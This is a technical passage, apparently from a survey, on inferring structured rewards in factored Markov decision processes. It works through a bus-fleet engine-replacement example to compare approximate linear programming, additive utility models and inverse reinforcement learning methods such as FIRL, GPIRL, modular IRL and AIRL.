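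**3. Find the maximum one variable at a time.** In the fleet, each term contains one engine, so the maximum of the sum is the sum of the maxima. The program gets an extra variable u_i for each engine, which must be at least the value of c_i when the engine is new and at least its value when the engine is worn. One more constraint is 0 ≥ −0.1w_0 + Σ_i u_i. That makes 41 inequalities for each action and 861 in total, instead of 22 million.

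When the terms share variables, the third step needs variable elimination. Guestrin and colleagues illustrate it with four two-valued variables, here called A, B, C and D, and the problem of maximising

f(A,B) + g(A,C) + j(B,D) + k(C,D)

Only j and k contain D. For each combination of B and C, the planner finds the better value of D and records the result as a new function e(B,C). It then eliminates C from g + e in the same way, which leaves a function of A and B to maximise. This takes 23 arithmetic operations, while checking all 16 combinations takes 63.

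In the linear program the weights are still unknown, so the planner can't compute e. Instead, each of its four values becomes a variable in the program, with the constraint

e(B,C) ≥ j(B,D) + k(C,D) for both values of D

Guestrin and colleagues prove that a set of weights satisfies the new constraints exactly when it satisfies the original ones. All the approximation comes from the choice of basis functions.

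### The fleet's solution

If the average counts every state equally, the program sets w_0 to −157.27 and the weight of each worn engine to −1.82. The best action under these values is to replace a worn engine whenever there is one.

For a single engine, a new one was worth only 1.38 more than a worn one, because the owner could replace a worn engine at once. In the fleet, about half the new engines wear out each period and the mechanic replaces only one, so on average about 18 of the 20 are worn. A new engine saves 1 now and has a 50% chance of saving 1 again next period, and so on. After discounting, these savings add up to 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82.

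Because these 20 engines are identical, the answer can be checked by solving an MDP whose state is just the number of worn engines. The policy is optimal. The approximate values are correct to within 0.001 in every state except the one in which all the engines are new, where the approximate value is −157.27 and the true value is −157.91. The term that depends on all 20 engines still matters, but only in that state, one of about a million. The approximation would probably be worse if engines wore out about as fast as the mechanic could replace them, because the wait for a replacement would then depend on how many other engines were worn.

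### What governs the cost

The computation that elimination requires depends on the largest function it creates. A graph called a cost network links any two variables that appear in the same term. Eliminating a variable links all its remaining neighbours to each other. The induced width is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when it is eliminated, and the size of the program grows exponentially with this width, not with the total number of variables.

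The width depends on both the problem and the order of elimination. Finding the best order is NP-hard, although good heuristics exist. A star-shaped computer network has a small width if the central machine affects the others. If all the others affect the central machine, looking one period ahead produces a term that contains every machine, and the tables grow exponentially. Guestrin and colleagues could still solve a version of this problem in which the central machine is affected by one randomly selected neighbour at a time, by storing separate rules for each selection instead of one large table.

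In small problems, the factored program is larger than one that lists every state. For a ring of four machines, it has 204 constraints and 149 variables, compared with 80 constraints and 5 variables. As machines are added, the factored program grows with the square of their number, while the program that lists every state grows exponentially.

### Results on large problems

Guestrin and colleagues reported results for problems with more than 10^40 states from experiments they ran in the early 2000s, some on a workstation with 256 MB of memory. Besides the linear program, they tested a form of policy iteration, which alternates between approximately evaluating a policy and improving it. On the ring network, its running time grew roughly with the cube of the number of machines, so doubling the number of machines multiplied the time by about eight.

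The true optimal value could be computed only for networks of up to 10 machines. In a star with up to six outer machines, the approximate values were off by 12%, but the resulting policy was as good as the optimal one. In a ring of eight, with basis functions for neighbouring pairs, the values were off by about 10% and the policy was 6% worse than optimal. A policy can be close to optimal even when its underlying values are inaccurate, because choosing the best action only requires the values to rank the actions correctly.

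For larger networks, policy iteration guarantees that the loss is at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the largest error in the Bellman equation, or 38 times that error at the discount factor of 0.95 used in the experiments. The linear program has no general guarantee for the policy it produces, but it was much faster. The time saved made it possible to add basis functions over three neighbouring machines, which produced better policies than policy iteration found with single-machine functions.

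They also compared the linear program with Apricodd, which represents the value function as a decision diagram that groups states of equal value. The two did about equally well on networks of four or five machines, but Apricodd became slower and produced worse policies as the network grew, because it had to give the same value to very different states. Apricodd was faster on a problem designed to suit it, in which the exact value function had few distinct values.

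Exact elimination is impractical on a large grid of computers because the width of an n-by-n grid is n. Kveton and Hauskrecht (2012), in *Partitioned Linear Programming Approximations for MDPs*, split each large constraint into several small ones that together imply it. Any solution still satisfies the original program, though it may not be the best one, and the running time on the grid becomes polynomial in n. On test networks, the largest of which had more than 2^100 states, their policies earned at least 95% of the reward earned by policies from the original program. They acknowledge that their error bound is too loose to explain such good results, and they chose the splits by a rule of thumb.

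### What an additive reward assumes about preferences

An additive reward saves space, but it is also an assumption about what the owner wants. Decision theorists have made this assumption precise in terms of choices between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, call a set of variables additively independent if a person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each variable, taken separately, the same probabilities. This holds exactly when the person's utility is a sum of functions of one variable each.

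Their example of a person who violates the condition involves health and wealth:

| Outcome | Utility | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy and wealthy | 5 | 25% | 50% |
| Healthy only | 2 | 25% | 0% |
| Wealthy only | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| Neither | 0 | 25% | 50% |

Both lotteries give a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth. But A has an expected utility of 2 and B has 2.5, because this person values health more when they are also wealthy, and vice versa. No additive utility can represent these preferences. The violation is easy to miss, because the person prefers health whether rich or poor, and wealth whether healthy or ill. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) mentions a more obvious violation, in which the choice between red and white wine depends on the main course.

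If the fleet's reward is additive, the owner doesn't care whether two engines tend to be worn at the same time or at different times, as long as each engine is worn just as often either way. An owner whose two buses serve the same route might care a lot, because passengers can take the other bus if only one breaks down.

Generalised additive independence relaxes the condition. It requires the person to be indifferent only between lotteries that give the same joint probabilities to each of several chosen groups of variables, and the groups may overlap. Bacchus and Grove show that this holds exactly when the utility is a sum of one function per group. One extra local reward with both engines in its scope can then represent the owner's concern about the shared route. This adds four numbers if the reward depends only on the engines' condition. Braziunas and Boutilier (2006), in *Preference Elicitation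 and Generalized Additive Utility*, describe purely additive models as often too restrictive and generalised ones as much harder to elicit.

The wider scopes also make planning require more computation, because every pair of variables in a local reward adds a link to the cost network. If an owner's contract imposes a penalty whenever more than five engines are worn, the reward depends on all 20 engines at once, and local rewards over small groups of variables can't represent it.

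When groups of variables overlap, their local utility functions are not unique. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) considers the sum u_1(x_1,x_2) + u_2(x_2,x_3). Adding any function of x_2 to u_1 and subtracting it from u_2 leaves the total unchanged. In the paper's example, u_1 is 10 for one value of x_2 and 5 for another, and such a shift changes these to 5 and 10. The local function alone therefore doesn't show which value the person prefers, so the paper's method has to hold the neighbouring variables fixed when asking people about local utilities.

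The fleet's original reward has less of this freedom because its scopes don't overlap. Only constants can move between engines, for example by adding 1 to all four values for engine 1 and subtracting 1 from all four for engine 2. The total reward stays the same in every state, so an observer can't detect such a change from behaviour, and it doesn't affect any prediction.

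## Methods that already learn structured rewards

The fleet's reward was easy to write down because the scopes were given. An observer with a service record may not know which variables the owner cares about, or whether two worn engines on the same route matter more than two on different routes. Several methods learn this structure along with the reward. Most of them were tested on simulated demonstrators, and few also use factored transitions.

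### Building features from simple tests

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a long list of component features, which are simple facts about a state such as "engine 1 is worn". Their algorithm, FIRL, knows the transition model and alternates between two steps:

1. **Optimisation.** Find a reward that makes the demonstrated actions optimal and is as close as possible to one that the current features can express. The constraints are linear, like Ng and Russell's, and the distance is squared, so this is a quadratic program.
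2. **Fitting.** Fit a regression tree to that reward, using the component features as yes-or-no tests. Each leaf of the tree becomes a feature for the next round.

Each leaf corresponds to a logical conjunction of the answers that lead to it. If the owner strongly dislikes having both buses on a route in poor condition, the tree can test engine 1 and then engine 2, and give the leaf for two worn engines its own reward. The variables tested on the way to a leaf serve as a scope, which the algorithm infers from behaviour.

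Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with two styles of driver. The "lawful" driver avoided high speeds in the right lane, and the "outlaw" driver slowed down near police cars. Their supplementary comparison reports results for the lawful style, including the feature distance, which compares each policy's feature counts with the demonstrator's.

| Method | Actions mispredicted | Feature distance | Average speed |
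|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| Boosted maximum margin planning, started from a speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random policy | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

Abbeel and Ng's method did little better than chance here because most of the supplied features were irrelevant. The boosted method, which also constructs features, matched the demonstrator's average speed exactly, but its policy sometimes sped in the right lane. In videos on a new stretch of highway, FIRL reproduces both styles.

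The evidence for transfer is weaker when demonstrations are noisy. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) tested FIRL and a newer algorithm, GPIRL, on "objectworld", a grid scattered with coloured objects. The reward is positive near objects of two particular colours, negative near the first colour alone and zero elsewhere, and the other colours don't affect it. Each algorithm learned a reward in one grid, then applied it in four new grids with the objects in different places. With 16 or more demonstrations, the reward GPIRL learned worked as well as the true one. FIRL did consistently worse, probably because it assumes that the demonstrator is optimal.

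GPIRL uses softmax choice instead, and models the reward as a Gaussian process, a distribution over smooth functions. The prior correlation between the rewards of two states depends on

exp(−½ Σ_k Λ_k (x_k − x'_k)²)

where x_k and x'_k are the values of feature k in the two states. The algorithm learns the weights Λ_k. If Λ_k is zero, the reward doesn't depend on feature k, so the weights pick out the relevant variables. They don't show whether those variables act separately or in combination.

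A regression tree also represents additive rewards badly. In a period when the mechanic does nothing, the fleet's reward is minus the number of worn engines. Changing the condition of any engine changes this total, so a tree that tests engines one at a time needs a leaf for each of the 1,048,576 states. A sum of features needs only 20 features, each indicating whether a particular engine is worn.

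Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow such sums. Several conjunctions can apply in the same state, and the reward is the sum of their weights. A prior favours few conjunctions built from few simple features, without fixing either number in advance. The sampler repeatedly proposes to add, remove or negate a feature, or to change a weight, and accepts or rejects each proposal as in Bayesian IRL.

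On a version of objectworld where the true rewards were 1, −2 and 0, their method found four conjunctions, while FIRL produced 21 features. Two of the four conjunctions include an irrelevant third colour. Within nine cells of an object of that colour, the learned rewards are 8.61 in the good region and −18.82 in the bad one, a ratio of −2.2 instead of −2. Elsewhere, the ratio is only −1.2. The learned formula is easy to read but partly wrong, and a reader who doesn't know the true reward might mistake the third colour for a real preference.

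Choi and Kim's method beat FIRL in new objectworlds and roughly matched GPIRL when demonstrations were optimal. It beat both when the demonstrator sometimes acted at random. It did slightly worse than GPIRL on a simulated highway. Choi and Kim also applied it to 500 trips by San Francisco taxi drivers on a network of 20,531 road segments, with features such as the speed limit and the angle of each turn.

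All three algorithms need someone to list the simple features. In *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) instead generate candidate features from the state variables, including products of two variables. They estimate the probability of each demonstrated trajectory and keep the features that best predict it. Maximum-entropy IRL then finds the weights. The resulting reward is a weighted sum of these features, so it is additive with small scopes.

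They tested the method on four simulated robots, with demonstrations from agents trained on the true rewards. The table gives the average true reward that new policies earned.

| Robot | Weights in the learned reward | Selected features | AIRL | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 5,514 | 5,264 | 2,186 | 6,806 |
| Walker2d | 16 | 3,108 | 1,856 | 872 | 4,242 |
| Hopper | 10 | 2,110 | 1,289 | 628 | 2,901 |
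| Ant | 20 | 2,236 | −1,189 | −389 | 1,970 |

The two adversarial methods used reward networks with 609 parameters. A short list of weights is also easy to edit. When Baimukashev and colleagues changed one weight for the HalfCheetah, its average speed rose from 0.12 to 0.17 or fell to 0.09, depending on the setting, although speeds varied a good deal within each one. The selection step is less reliable for problems like the engine's, because a trajectory can be common when the transitions make it likely, even if the demonstrator doesn't value it. This may matter less for simulated robots, whose movements are close to deterministic.

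### Rewards over objects

A reward with a separate weight for each engine in a fleet of twenty buses has no weight for the engine of a twenty-first. Relational methods describe a state by the facts that hold among its objects, and write the reward with variables that can stand for any object. For example, the rule "any worn engine that is kept adds −1 to the reward" applies to a fleet of any size.

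In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains*, Munzer, Piot and colleagues (2015) learn structured rewards as trees in three steps. They train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's actions and treat its scores as action values. They then reverse the Bellman equation to get the reward those values imply on sampled transitions. Finally, they fit a tree whose tests are relations such as "block X is on block Y".

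Between the first two steps, they use potential shaping to find a reward with few distinct values, which a small tree can represent. This improved performance in all their tests. However, simplicity alone doesn't identify the true reward. The engine's true reward has three distinct values (0, −1 and −2), and no shaped version has fewer. Five other shaped versions also have three, not counting those that differ only by an added constant. In one of them, keeping and replacing a worn engine both have a reward of −0.89.

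The tests used a world of blocks that an agent could move one at a time. Optimal policies demonstrated two tasks, stacking all the blocks in a tower and putting them all on the floor. Fifteen demonstrations and 300 random transitions were enough to learn both rewards well.

Changing the number of blocks hardly affected the stacking reward. The unstacking reward often failed to transfer, because in a world of five blocks "all the blocks are on the floor" and "five blocks have nothing on top of them" describe the same states. The demonstrations gave the learner no reason to prefer the first description. When Munzer and colleagues combined demonstrations that used four blocks with others that used five, the learned reward transferred to six blocks. A fleet owner's records might likewise need to cover fleets of different sizes, since a rule about the number of worn engines and a rule about their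 proportion are indistinguishable in a fleet of fixed size.

The same mixture also worked for 15 blocks, which have 6.6 × 10^13 states, compared with 501 for five blocks. With a shallower tree, in more than 98% of states the learned reward led only to actions that the demonstrator would also consider optimal. Training directly on 15 blocks achieved this in about 85% of states. A standard planner then used the rewards learned in the small worlds to complete both tasks in over 95% of attempts.

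A relational policy learned directly from the demonstrations transferred between sizes just as well, so these results don't show that inferring a reward was necessary. The inferred reward helped when Munzer and colleagues made one block immovable, so that any tower had to start from that block. An agent with the inferred reward could train in the changed world and recovered much of its performance, while the copied policy had no reward to learn from and continued to perform poorly.

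Munzer and colleagues claim that a factored model could not transfer a reward across problem sizes, even with specially designed features. That seems too strong for a fleet of identical engines, where a single feature, the number of worn engines, defines a reward for any number of buses. Relational learning is more useful when nobody knows which counts and relations to include.

Another way to find a transferable reward is to keep only the variables that behave alike across several environments. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (2025) uses simulated ants, each with a different pair of legs disabled. The legs move differently in each ant, but the torso moves in much the same way, so a reward that depends only on the torso can carry over to an ant with other legs disabled. The method learns this abstraction from at least two environments, so a designer does not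 have to choose the torso.

### Sums of small tasks

Modular IRL assumes that the demonstrator handles several small tasks at once, each with its own few variables. Rothkopf and Ballard (2013), in *Modular Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Visuomotor Behavior*, studied walking as a combination of following a path, avoiding obstacles and approaching targets. The value of a step is the sum of its values for the separate tasks:

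Q(s,a) = Σ_i w_i Q_i(s_i,a)

Here s_i contains only the variables that matter for task i, such as the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, and Q_i is the action value when that task has a reward of standard size. Doubling a task's reward doubles its action values, so the observer can solve each small MDP once and scale the result by w_i. If the agent chooses by softmax, finding the weights w_i is then an ordinary logit problem, however many combinations of paths, obstacles and targets there are.

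In Rothkopf and Ballard's simulations, a modest amount of data was enough to estimate the weights well and to predict behaviour in new arrangements of objects. In 2018, Zhang, Rothkopf and colleagues applied a modular method to people walking in virtual reality. They estimated a separate reward and discount factor for each task, and an artificial agent with these estimates could reproduce people's paths in environments not used for fitting.

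The sum can be wrong when tasks compete for the same action. In the fleet, each engine is a small task. An observer who solves each task as though its engine could be replaced at any time would calculate that replacing a worn engine is worth 0.24 more than keeping it. With one mechanic for 20 buses, the true advantage is 0.64, because an engine that isn't replaced now may wait a long time. An observer who knew the noise scale would explain the mechanic's stronger preference by giving every engine a weight of 2.6 instead of 1. If all the tasks compete equally, their relative weights are still right. But a bus with its own mechanic would get the true weight of 1, so it would seem less than half as important as the others when it is equally important.

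Rewards can also be divided among several agents. Natarajan and colleagues (2010) inferred a separate reward for each agent from the agents' uncoordinated behaviour, then had a central controller maximise a weighted sum of these rewards. In a simulation of traffic signals, the controller outperformed the demonstrators. Choosing the weights requires a judgement about whose reward matters more.

### Goals and rewards with memory

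Some demonstrators are better described as pursuing one goal than as trading off many costs. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2020) infers which of several possible goals a demonstrator has. It describes the world in a symbolic planning language, where each action has preconditions and changes only a few facts, so the transitions are factored. The reward is for reaching the goal.

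Their planner is limited, unlike those in most of the models so far. It searches for a plan for a random, limited amount of time, follows the partial plan it has found, and searches again when that plan runs out. The observer keeps a collection of guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. When a new action arrives, guesses that predicted it gain probability, and the observer extends only the plans that have run out, which avoids computing a full policy for every goal.

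Someone who uses their only key on the wrong door may have failed to plan far enough ahead, but under a softmax model, the mistake counts as evidence that they didn't want what was behind the other door. In the experiments, the bounded-planner model inferred goals more accurately than Bayesian IRL baselines, including from trajectories with failures and backtracking. It requires a list of possible goals and a description of how limited planners search.

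A reward can also depend on what happened earlier. The fleet's owner might mind a breakdown only when the same route had one in the previous period. A reward machine, which is a simple kind of program, represents such a reward with a small set of memory states, a rule for moving between them and a reward for each move. Adding the memory state to the MDP's state makes the reward depend only on the present again.

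*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers the machine from behaviour. The search starts from a random machine and repeatedly changes some of its rules, solving the resulting MDP each time to measure how well softmax choice explains the demonstrations. It often accepts worse machines at first, but does so less often as it goes on. A prior favours rules that leave the memory unchanged and give no reward.

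They tested this on three small gridworlds. In the first, the agent had to collect a cup of coffee and take it to an office without touching the decorations. The noisy demonstrator earned 0.55 on average, and an agent that optimised the inferred machine earned 0.68. In the second, which added a second coffee machine whose stronger coffee was worth twice as much, the demonstrator earned 1.37 and the agent earned 2. In the third, both earned 1. The observer was told the number of memory states and the possible reward values. Even in these small problems, millions of machines were possible.

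### Asking about the reward

An observer who can ask the owner questions may need much less structure in the demonstrations. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) start with an upper and a lower bound on each reward and narrow them with questions of the form "Is r(s,a) ≥ b?". They stop when the remaining uncertainty can no longer cause a large loss.

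They measure that loss by minimax regret. Let f be the discounted state-action counts of the policy that the system would choose, g those of any other policy, and R the set of rewards that remain possible. The minimax regret is

min_f max_{r∈R} max_g (r·g − r·f)

The expression in brackets is how much better g would be than f under the reward r. The system chooses f to minimize this difference in the worst case.

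Suppose replacing an engine costs 2, keeping a new one costs nothing, and running a worn one has an unknown cost between 0 and 1.6. If the engine starts new, never replacing it could lose up to 6.88, and replacing it whenever it is worn could lose up to 6.21. Choosing between these two policies at random, with nearly equal probabilities, reduces the worst expected loss to 3.26.

The system now asks about the midpoint: "Is r(worn, keep) ≥ −0.8?" The true reward is −1, so the owner answers no, and the running cost must be between 0.8 and 1.6. Replacing worn engines is optimal whenever this cost exceeds 0.76. The minimax regret is therefore zero and the system stops asking questions, although the upper bound on the cost is still twice the lower bound. If the owner had answered yes, the minimax regret would have fallen to 0.32.

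Regan and Boutilier compare two ways of choosing the next question. One is to ask about the reward with the widest bounds. The other is to multiply each width by how often that state and action occur, either under the current policy or under the policy that would outperform it by the most in the worst case, and ask about the reward with the largest product. In the engine example, the second method never leads to a question about replacing a new engine, because neither policy replaces one.

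Questions can also distinguish between rewards that lead to the same behaviour. The shaped engine reward from earlier gives −1.1 for keeping a worn engine, so asking the owner whether the reward for keeping one is at least −1.05 would distinguish it from the true reward. But the owner has to understand the question. Since people find it hard to put exact numbers on their preferences, Regan and Boutilier suggest asking them to choose between a certain outcome and a lottery. They also warn that people may confuse an action's immediate reward with its long-term value. An owner who says that replacing an engine is good may be thinking of next period's savings, and their method doesn't correct for this.

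Their exact calculation needs a yes-or-no variable for every state and action, or 22 million for the fleet. *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) considers factored MDPs with additive rewards and provides exact and approximate algorithms for finding robust policies. It tests them on the management of computer systems and on assistive technology. Because the rewards are additive, each answer can constrain many entries of the full reward table. In the fleet, a bound on the cost of running engine 7 when worn applies to about 10.5 million entries. If the owner's costs aren't additive, that bound can be wrong for many of them.

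In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) learn rewards from people's preferences instead of answers to questions about numerical bounds. Their algorithm chooses which feedback to request while it builds a reward tree that people can inspect.

### Structure in both the reward and the transitions

*Factorial Agent Markov Model* (Orlov-Savko, Jain et al., 2022) models a person whose behaviour depends on several hidden motives, such as which bus stop a pedestrian prefers and which side of the road they like to walk on. The method learns a policy for each combination of motives, without assuming that the person is rational. It doesn't infer a reward, so it can't predict how the person would plan if the road changed.

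*Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) comes closer to the factored problem. It uses linear regression to learn an additive reward whose scopes are known, and combines this with an algorithm that learns the transition probabilities and which variables affect which. But the learner observes a reward after each action, so it doesn't have to infer the reward from choices.

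Among the methods in the table, only modular IRL combines an additive reward, separate small transition models and evidence from choices. It does so by treating the tasks as if they didn't compete for later actions.

| Method | Evidence | Reward | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRL | Demonstrations | One conjunction per state | Known, not factored |
| GPIRL | Demonstrations | Smooth function of relevant features | Known, not factored |
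| Bayesian feature construction | Demonstrations | Sum of conjunctions | Known, not factored |
| Automatic feature selection | Demonstrations | Sum of terms with small scopes | Simulator, not factored |
| Relational IRL | Demonstrations and random transitions | Tree over objects and relations | Relational rules, observed through samples |
| Modular IRL | Demonstrations | Sum over tasks | Separate model for each task |
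| Symbolic goal inference | Demonstrations | One goal from a list | Factored |
| Reward machines | Demonstrations | Depends on a memory variable | Known, with only the memory kept separate |
| Regret-based elicitation, 2011 version | Answers to questions | Additive | Factored |
| Regression on observed rewards | Rewards | Additive, with known scopes | Factored and learned |

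## Adapting recent methods to factored models

Modular IRL solves a small problem for each task and adds up the results. Under softmax choice, this is exact when the tasks don't compete with each other. Suppose first that each of the 20 buses has its own mechanic, so the owner can keep or replace any engine whatever happens to the others. An action is then a list of 20 choices to keep or replace, and the full problem has 2^40 (about a trillion) combinations of state and action.

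### When the fleet splits into single engines

Each engine has its own transitions and its own term in the reward. Guess that the soft value is a sum with one term per engine, V(x) = Σ_i V_i(x_i). The action value is then also a sum:

Q(x,a) = Σ_i Q_i(x_i,a_i), where Q_i(x_i,a_i) = r_i(x_i,a_i) + γE[V_i(x'_i)|x_i,a_i]

The soft Bellman equation adds up exp(Q) over all combinations of treatments. The exponential of a sum is a product, and adding up a product over every combination gives the same result as multiplying the separate sums:

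Σ_a exp(Q(x,a)) = Π_i Σ_{a_i} exp(Q_i(x_i,a_i))

Taking the logarithm turns the product back into a sum, Σ_i V_i(x_i), in which each V_i solves the soft Bellman equation for one engine. The guess therefore satisfies the equation for the whole fleet, which has only one solution. Dividing exp(Q) by exp(V) shows that the policy is a product:

π(a|x) = Π_i π_i(a_i|x_i)

The log probability of the owner's record is then a sum over engines, so the observer can fit 20 small models separately.

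With one new engine and one worn one, the four combinations have these values:

| New engine | Worn engine | Action value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | −6.97 | 43% |
| Keep | Replace | −7.07 | 39% |
| Replace | Keep | −8.52 | 9% |
| Replace | Replace | −8.62 | 8% |

The probability of keeping both engines is 0.825 × 0.525 ≈ 0.43, consistent with the product rule. The soft value is −6.13, the sum of the two single-engine values.

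Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, prove a related theorem for the ordinary action values of a fixed policy. If the transitions, the reward and the policy all factor, Q is a sum with one term per decision. The soft version above fits their theorem, because the entropy of a product policy is also a sum over engines. The theorem holds as long as some grouping of states has this structure, even if the recorded state doesn't show the factors and the observer doesn't know the grouping. They also give examples in which Q is a sum although the transitions, the reward and the policy all fail to factor, so an observer can't conclude from an additive Q that the reward is additive.

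### One mechanic for two engines

If two buses share a mechanic who can replace at most one engine per period, the last row of the table is no longer available. The sum inside the logarithm then covers only the three remaining actions and doesn't factor into a product, and solving the soft Bellman equation again gives a value that isn't a sum over engines. The first engine to become worn lowers the value by 1.07 and the second lowers it by 1.20, because two worn engines have to wait for the same mechanic. In a sum over identical engines, both decreases would be the same size.

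The treatment of each engine now depends on the other:

| Engine | Other engine | Kept, with separate mechanics | Kept, with a shared mechanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | 82.5% | 84.5% |
| New | Worn | 82.5% | 89.7% |
| Worn | New | 52.5% | 54.7% |
| Worn | Worn | 52.5% | 65.8% |

Suppose an observer ignores this and fits a separate model to each engine. Over a long record, the owner keeps 87.6% of new engines and 59.7% of worn ones. The observer infers a running cost of 1.03, which is nearly right, and a replacement cost of 2.48, when the true cost is 2. The extra 0.48 comes from the scarcity of the mechanic's time, which the observer mistakes for the owner's dislike of replacing engines. With 20 engines and one mechanic, the same method gives a replacement cost of about 5.5.

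These costs reproduce the average frequencies, so checking those frequencies wouldn't reveal the mistake. The mistake matters when the number of mechanics changes. If the owner of the two buses hired a second mechanic, the observer would still predict that the owner keeps 59.7% of worn engines, but the true figure would fall to 52.5%.

Most of the error comes from using the wrong list of actions, and much less from treating the value as a sum. The best additive approximation to the two-engine value is off by at most 0.03 in any state. Combined with the correct list of three actions, it predicts all four percentages in the last column to within 0.7 percentage points. In this example, the observer can approximate the value with little loss of accuracy but has to describe the limit on joint actions exactly. The approximation could be worse in a larger fleet, where many engines compete at once.

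### Feature matching

Abbeel and Ng's method needs the fewest changes because it uses only feature counts. With two features per engine, the 20-engine fleet has 40 counts. The observer can estimate these from how often each engine ran worn and how often the owner replaced it, without tabulating combinations of engines. A reward term for two engines on the same route would need the frequencies for that pair.

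With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations rises from about 1,750 trajectories for one engine to about 59,000 for the fleet. This is a 34-fold increase, while the number of states grows by a factor of more than 500,000.

The planning step does need an approximation. For each new set of weights, the algorithm has to find a good policy, which the factored linear program can supply. The policy's counts have to come from simulation, because a shared mechanic makes each engine's future depend on all the others. An imperfect planner doesn't invalidate the final guarantee. The algorithm stops when, for every allowed set of weights, some policy on its list comes within ε of the demonstrator, and this condition doesn't depend on how the planner found the policies. However, a poor planner can delay the stop or prevent it.

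### Maximum entropy

The gradient in maximum-entropy IRL is the observed feature counts minus the predicted ones, so it also has only 40 entries for the fleet. Predicting the counts requires the softmax policy, which the logarithm makes hard to compute. The log-sum has only 21 terms in each state, one for each action of the shared mechanic, but its value depends on the condition of all 20 engines, so the observer needs it in about a million states.

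The factored linear program avoided listing the states by giving each action its own constraint. This works for an ordinary maximum, because a number is at least as large as the maximum of several others if it is at least as large as each of them. The soft version has to satisfy

Σ_a exp(Q(x,a) − V(x)) ≤ 1 for every x

which puts all 21 actions in the same constraint. Each term is a product of local functions, but their sum isn't, so variable elimination can't treat the actions one at a time.

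An observer could avoid the problem by assuming that the owner plans with the ordinary maximum and applies softmax only to the present choice. This is Ramachandran and Amir's choice model, and it would leave the factored linear program unchanged. But it is a different assumption about the owner, and it already distorted the inferred costs of a single engine. The gap between the models can also grow with the size of the fleet, because the log-sum can exceed the maximum by up to log 21, or about 3, in each period.

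The alternative is to keep the soft model and fit an additive value by regression on a sample of states. The two-engine example suggests that this can work well, but there is no general guarantee about the inferred reward.

### Two-step and temporal-difference estimators

Two-step estimators avoid planning by working from the observed policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) brought Hotz and Miller's representation of the value into machine learning for this reason. Rawat and Rust consider combining it with temporal-difference learning a promising direction for both fields. For the fleet, the method uses the choice probabilities and the discounted future counts of each feature, both of which need some care.

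No record covers a million states, so the observer has to estimate the probabilities with a model that generalises between states. Fitting each engine's replacement rate is a bad choice because, as the table shows, this rate depends on the rest of the fleet. It is better to compare each replacement with replacing nothing. In the two-engine example, the log odds of replacing a worn engine against replacing nothing are 0.02 if the other engine is new and 0.08 if it is worn. For a new engine, they are −1.49 and −1.46. The log odds barely change with the other engine's condition because most of what that engine contributes is the same for both actions and cancels. If the value were exactly additive, the log odds would depend only on the engine being replaced.

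The future counts are harder to estimate. With separate mechanics, the expected number of future replacements of engine 7 depends only on engine 7, so one small regression per feature is enough. With a shared mechanic, it also depends on how many other engines are waiting. Adusumilli and Eckardt's basis functions can approximate this dependence. A sum of functions that each depend on one engine's condition and treatment has 61 free coefficients for the fleet. Adding functions of every pair of engines raises this to as many as 1,771, which keeps the matrix manageable but is a lot to estimate from a short record. Larger scopes reduce the approximation error but increase the sampling noise, so the observer has to balance the two by testing on held-out data.

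Tang and colleagues' work on healthcare illustrates this trade-off. They write Q as a sum of terms, each of which can depend on the full state but only one decision. For 20 keep-or-replace decisions, this reduces the number of free values in each state from 1,048,576 to 21. The restriction always lowers the variance of the estimate, but it introduces bias when decisions interact. In an example with two decisions, they varied the interaction from −4 to 4. The estimated values were wrong whenever the interaction wasn't zero, but the best action still had the highest estimated value for every interaction from −1 upwards.

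This protects someone who only needs a policy, but not an observer who infers a reward from the same Q, because the missing interaction ends up in the inferred costs.

### GLADIUS, AIRL and local networks

GLADIUS trains one network for Q and another to predict the next state's value. An obvious adaptation would build both from small networks, one per engine, and add up their outputs. With separate mechanics, this additive form is exact. The second network even benefits from it, because V(x') is a sum of independent terms and each small network can learn to predict its own. The variance that the second network has to remove also adds up over engines, so omitting that network would do more damage in a large fleet than in a small one.

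When engines share a mechanic, Q can't be split into a separate term for each engine, because Q includes the future value, which depends on the engines jointly. The additive assumption should instead apply to the reward, which GLADIUS obtains by subtracting the predicted future value from Q. A better design would therefore let Q include terms for groups of engines and penalise any non-additive part of the implied reward.

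The anchor action also needs replacing, because even doing nothing in the fleet has an unknown reward, the total running cost of the worn engines. Assumptions about the separate terms of the reward can replace the anchor, as in the identification argument below.

AIRL can use the same design, with its reward g and potential h each written as a sum over engines. The potential has to match the soft value, so a purely additive h fails when the soft value isn't additive. AIRL's recovery theorem doesn't cover even the one-engine case, so it gives no guarantee for the fleet.

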